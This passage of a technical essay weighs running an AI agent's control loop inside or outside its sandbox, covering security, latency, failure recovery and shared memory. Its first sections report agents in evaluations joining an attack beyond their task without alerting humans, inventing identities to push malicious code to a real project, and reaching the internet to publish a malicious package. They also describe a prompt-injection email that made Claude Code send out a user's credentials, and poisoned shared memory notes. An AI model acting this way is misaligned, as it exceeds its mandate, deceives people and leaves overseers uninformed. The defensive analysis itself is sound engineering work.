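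The tasks also gave the agents a reason to look for a way out. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the board. An evaluator could remove tasks that have no solution and let an agent end its run by reporting that a task seems impossible.

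Agents also need a way to report what other agents are doing. METR searched all its transcripts and found only three to six cases of an agent considering alerting a human. None did, sometimes because the agent saw no way to reach anyone. A reporting channel would have been easy to add, but most of these agents knew the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That is a reason to improve the models and their tasks too, but the controls are still needed. The agents in July exploited several weaknesses, and fixing any of them would have made the attack harder.

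### Internet access that the tester left open

An agent with internet access can cause harm without escaping its sandbox. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes evaluations that UK AISI ran in late July with the internet deliberately available. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Some invented identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. A loop outside the sandbox would have passed such actions on if its rules allowed internet use. A network policy that let agents read pages but not create accounts or post messages would have been more useful than moving the loop.

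In four other incidents, Anthropic told Claude models that they had no internet access during security exercises, but the models reached real systems. One model published a malicious software package that 15 machines installed. Wherever the control loop runs, the tester has to check that the sandbox is actually offline by trying to connect from inside it before the exercise starts.

### A harmful prompt from the user

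In OpenAI's evaluations, nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. But in Anthropic's internal exercise of February 2026, the harmful request came from the agent's own user. A researcher had emailed the user, a colleague, a prompt that led Claude Code to send out the user's cloud credentials.

Claude complied with this particular prompt in 24 of 25 attempts, but that rate doesn't measure how many employees would fall for the email.

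If the loop had run on a remote server, it would have received the same prompt from the same legitimate user, and the model would have returned the same tool calls. A request for approval would have gone to the person who had just agreed to run the task. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have done the same thing.

Limits on files and network connections work even if no one notices the trick. If Claude cannot read the credentials, it cannot send them. If the network policy blocks the outside address, the upload fails even after Claude has read the file.

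The network rule should not let the user approve exceptions, because this user would probably have approved one. It also has to restrict what agents can do at permitted addresses, or the data could leave through one of them, as it did from Cowork.

Running the commands in a remote sandbox might also have prevented the theft, because the credentials file was on the colleague's laptop and not in the sandbox. The protection would have been the same with the loop inside that sandbox, and it would have been lost if the colleague had copied the credentials there for the task.

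The exercise nearly created its own shared-service problem. Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack and might follow the instructions. The staff added a distinctive piece of text to the conversation so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. Such a marker cannot stop an agent that has read the prompt, so each of those agents would need its own limits on files and network connections.

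## What does each placement cost in speed, reliability and engineering?

Teams often start with the loop inside the sandbox because, as Rivet notes, it is simple to set up. The loop and the tools it runs share one process tree and one filesystem, so the loop can start the test runner as an ordinary child process, and no command has to cross a network. Existing agents run unchanged because, as Luzzardi explains, they read their skills and memories from local files.

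Running the loop inside the sandbox saves developers work at first, but they lose some of that saving later. Chase points out that they have to rebuild and redeploy the container image whenever they change the agent, whereas they can update a loop on their own server immediately. They may also have to build the connection that carries messages into the sandbox if their provider doesn't supply one.

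### Time to the first response

Anthropic moved the loop of Managed Agents out of the container mainly to protect credentials and recover from failures, but the service also became faster. Time to first token, the wait between accepting a task and producing the first piece of a response, fell by roughly 60% at the median. At the 95th percentile, which only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed, it fell by more than 90%.

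In the old design, every session had to wait while the service created a container, cloned the repository, started the harness and fetched pending events before the loop could call the model, even if the session never ran a command. The new loop reads the events from the session log and calls the model straight away. It creates a container only when a tool call needs one.

In many sessions, this only postpones the wait. If a developer asks the agent to fix a failing test, the first words appear sooner, but the agent still has to wait for the container before it can work on the repository. A question about what an error message means may never need a container. Total time therefore falls most in a service where many sessions need no sandbox, or need one late. Anthropic doesn't report what share of its sessions are like this or how many seconds the waits last, so another company can't assume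 it would get the same improvement.

An outside loop can also hide some of the remaining delay. *SpecBox* (2026) proposes starting the sandbox the agent will probably need while the model is still writing its reply. A loop inside the sandbox can't do this on its first model call, because the sandbox must already be running for the loop to make that call. In either design, a provider can reduce the delay by keeping sandboxes running in reserve.

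### How long a sandbox takes to start

Published start-up times vary widely because benchmarks measure different things. ComputeSDK's *Burst TTI Benchmark* launches many sandboxes at once and measures the time from each request to the first successful command. The median was 0.36 seconds at the sandbox company Blaxel, 0.64 at Modal and 1.11 at E2B.

A sandbox that can run a command may not yet have everything the task needs. Storm and Workman (2026), in *Unpacking sandbox startup latency*, write for Modal that booting the container is usually the smallest part of the wait, and that cloning a repository or installing packages usually takes much longer. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, measured the wait for a sandbox whose image included three large Python packages and was not already stored on the host. The sandbox was ready after 17.4 seconds, including 15.0 seconds to download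 and unpack the layer containing the packages.

Preparing packages in advance shortens this considerably. Importing a package took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds when it was already on disk in compiled form. Restoring a memory snapshot with the package already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds.

### A worked latency sum

An outside loop adds a network delay to every command, while both designs must wait for a sandbox to start if the session uses one. Data from real usage gives an idea of how these delays compare. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers using Claude Code and Codex. The median session had 25 tool calls, and one in ten had at least 176. The median tool call took 0.3 seconds, and the median model step took about 5 seconds.

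We compare two invented sessions based on those figures. One runs 176 commands of 0.3 seconds each, and the other runs five commands of two minutes each, such as full test suites. We assume that each command follows one 5-second model step. Rivet estimates the extra network delay at roughly 10 milliseconds per call within one data centre, and we assume 100 milliseconds for a distant sandbox.

| Time | 176 short commands | 5 long commands |
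|---|---|---|
| Model steps and commands | 933 s | 625 s |
| Network delay, same data centre | 1.8 s | 0.05 s |
| Network delay, distant sandbox | 17.6 s | 0.5 s |
| One sandbox start, at E2B's median | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| One sandbox start, with a large image not yet on the host | 17.4 s | 17.4 s |

When the loop and sandbox are in the same data centre, the network adds less than 0.2% to the running time of either session. With a distant sandbox, the network delays the session of short commands about as much as one very slow start would, but it barely slows the session of long commands.

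To compare the placements across a whole service, let *S* be the start-up time, *n* the average number of commands in a session that uses a sandbox, *d* the network delay per command and *p* the share of sessions that need a sandbox. With the loop inside, every session waits *S*. With the loop outside, the average extra wait is *p*(*S* + *nd*). The outside loop is therefore faster on average when

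*p* < *S* / (*S* + *nd*).

The average session that Zhu and colleagues recorded had about 101 tool calls. If all of them went to a sandbox in the same data centre that starts in 1.1 seconds, the outside loop would be faster when fewer than about 52% of sessions needed the sandbox. If the sandbox took 17.4 seconds to start, that limit would rise to about 95%. With a distant sandbox, the limits fall to about 10% and 63%. By this calculation, a coding service that runs tests in every session gains no speed from the outside loop, but it loses only about one second per session if the sandbox is in the same data centre.

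The sum treats all tool calls alike, but the same delay slows very quick calls proportionally more. According to SyFI TraceLab, the project's website, Claude Code's median file read takes 27 milliseconds, so a 100-millisecond delay would make it take nearly five times as long. Users would notice this mainly in an agent that reads hundreds of files one by one. A builder can reduce the number of trips by letting the model request several reads in one step.

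Most tool time is not spent on the network. On the same website, calls longer than a minute make up 3.4% of calls but 83.6% of the time. Zhu and colleagues also found a median of 0.13 seconds per Codex call that the program did not report as execution time, which may include approvals and starting a shell. That is more than ten times Rivet's estimate of network time.

### Saving progress

An outside loop survives the loss of its sandbox, but the server that runs the loop can still fail. Mendral's sessions last for hours, so a loop held only in a server's memory would be lost whenever Mendral released a new version, as Browser Use's agents were. Luzzardi solved this by running the loop on Inngest, a service for long-running functions. Inngest saves the result of each turn as a separate step. After a restart, the loop continues from the last saved step, much as a new Managed Agents harness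 resumes from the session log.

Saved progress doesn't always show what happened just before the crash. If the sandbox uploads the fix and the server fails before recording the result, the new loop finds a request with no answer. Running a test twice is usually harmless, but repeating an upload or a database change may not be. The builder can give every call an identifier and have the tool reject duplicates, or have the new loop check the repository before retrying.

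Running the loop on ordinary web servers causes further problems because any server may handle any request. Rivet warns that two messages to the same agent can reach different servers, which then both run the loop and write to the agent's history. A request to cancel can also reach a server that isn't running the agent. Rivet recommends giving each agent an actor, which is a small, long-lived process with its own database. It argues that services built around saved steps become slow because they replay every earlier step after a restart. But Rivet sells an actor platform, and Mendral's choice suggests that saved steps are good enough for work that ends after a few hours.

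Sandboxes also fail often, since agents run all kinds of commands in them. A build may use up the memory, or a bad installation may leave the shell unable to find its programs. If the loop is inside, the code that should retry the work can fail at the same time. An outside loop can create a replacement, but the new sandbox won't have the packages the agent installed or the files it repaired, even though the conversation may still record those changes. The loop has to restore a snapshot from the right point in the conversation or tell the model what is missing. *Planarian* (2026) describes a sandbox manager that takes snapshots of files and processes between tool calls, which makes it easier to match a snapshot to the conversation.

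The first version of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, kept the agent and its sandbox in separate processes. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that one could crash while the other continued, which corrupted sessions. The second version therefore runs the loop and the tools in one process by default, and puts both in a container when the user wants isolation.

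In a 15-day comparison in production, the second version had 61% fewer failures caused by the system itself. This is evidence that splitting an agent badly can make it less reliable. But Wang and colleagues also replaced the configuration and the handling of saved state, so we can't tell from this figure how much the single process contributed. The second version also keeps an append-only event log and recovers from a crash in under 20 milliseconds. A loop inside the sandbox can therefore resume quickly too, provided a copy of the log survives the container.

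### Suspending the sandbox

The sandbox is often idle while the model is generating a response or the agent is waiting for a long job elsewhere. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems with the Aries* (Park, Kondrashov and colleagues, 2026) found that the processors in tool sandboxes were idle more than 80% of the time. Mendral suspends its sandbox whenever no command is running and resumes it for the next one.

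This is practical only if resuming is fast. Mendral's supplier, Blaxel, advertises resuming a sandbox in 25 milliseconds with memory and files intact. Luzzardi repeats that figure without giving measurements of his own. ComputeSDK's figure of 0.36 seconds for Blaxel doesn't contradict it, because that is the time to create a sandbox, which takes more work than resuming one.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports slower times for E2B's software running on the researchers' own machines, which took 1,072 milliseconds to save a sandbox and 425 to restore it. Their own research system restored one in about 2 milliseconds by copying only what had changed. It also saved the sandbox while the model was working, so the agent didn't have to wait.

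In the session of 176 short commands, resuming before each command would add 4.4 seconds at Blaxel's advertised speed and about 75 seconds at the speed measured for E2B. In the session of five long commands, resuming at the slower speed would add only about 2 seconds.

Frequent suspension can also cost more than it saves. Park and colleagues applied Amazon's prices for one kind of micro-VM to recorded tool calls. Shutting the sandbox down after every call cut the cost of running it by 65%, but the charges for saving and restoring it raised the total to 4.9 times the cost of leaving it on. Customers can pay only while code runs, as Beran points out, but whether this saves them money depends on how the provider charges for snapshots.

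A policy with less overhead is to suspend the sandbox only during long waits. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, 92% of the elapsed time was spent waiting for the user. The loop should check for background work first, because suspending the sandbox would freeze a build or test server that the agent left running.

Luzzardi argues that none of this is possible with the loop inside, because nobody can suspend the machine the loop runs on, but that is true only of the pauses between commands, when the loop has to be awake to receive the model's reply. An operator can suspend the whole agent while it waits for a person, if an outside service wakes it when the next message arrives.

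### Files in two places

Coding agents read skills from one folder and write notes for later sessions in another. At Mendral the sandbox is disposable, so a note saved there would disappear with it. Copying the notes to a database at the end of each session would preserve them, but two sessions running at once could change the same note, and each would work from an old copy until the other ended.

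Mendral therefore stores skills and memories in the database from the start. Its harness uses the file path to send each read, write or edit to the sandbox or the database. For the database, it limits each operation to the user's organisation and saves each write as a transaction. Both return results in the same form, so the model can treat everything as ordinary files.

Separate memory tools were easier to build, and Mendral used them at first. Luzzardi gives two reasons for dropping them. Each extra tool makes the prompt longer and gives the model another choice to get wrong, especially between two tools that do nearly the same thing. He also believes AI companies train their models on harnesses like Claude Code, so models handle its plain file tools best. The second reason is a plausible guess about private training methods.

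The interface needs constant upkeep, and shell commands still bypass it. New Claude Code features are usually built for a local filesystem, so Mendral has to adapt each one before its own agent can use it. Mendral also copied Claude Code's folder layout, and Luzzardi expects trouble if Anthropic changes it.

### One user or many

A developer working alone on a laptop needs little of this machinery. The files are already in one place, and only one person's notes go into memory. If the loop crashes, the developer can restart it and resume the saved session. Moving the loop to a server would solve problems this developer doesn't have, and it would mean giving up a ready-made agent.

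What users share matters more than how many there are. Browser Use gives each agent its own virtual machine with the loop inside, which works for many customers because their agents don't need a common memory. Mendral's engineers share skills and notes, and several may investigate the same incident at once. If two sessions change the same note, Mendral keeps only the later version. Luzzardi expects this rule to cause problems eventually, but making one agent wait for another could leave both stuck.

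When users share a machine, one user's agent can also disrupt another's. In the first version of OpenHands, one user's agent could visit so many web pages that its screenshots exhausted the container's resources and crashed other users' agents. A separate sandbox for each session, with fixed limits on memory and processor time, prevents this whether the loop runs inside or outside the sandbox.

The security case changes more when people with different rights share an agent. On a laptop, the agent acts for one person, and everything it can reach belongs to that person or their employer. Suppose two engineers share a sandbox with the loop inside, and only one of them is allowed to read the production database. A command from either session can use whatever the sandbox holds, so the second engineer gains the first one's access. Rivet concludes that the backend has to enforce per-user permissions.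 A loop outside the sandbox can identify who sent each request and use only that person's credentials for the resulting tool calls.

That loop then handles many people's credentials, so a flaw in it could expose the whole organisation, whereas a flaw on a laptop would expose only one developer. Keeping the credentials in a separate vault, as Managed Agents does, reduces this risk.

Per-user permissions also don't stop malicious instructions from spreading through the shared memory. If a hijacked agent in the second engineer's session saves a note containing such instructions and the first engineer's session loads it, the model may follow them using that session's access to the production database, and every permission check will pass. The harness can limit this risk by recording which session wrote each note and requiring a person to review the note before a session with greater access than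 the one that wrote it can load it.
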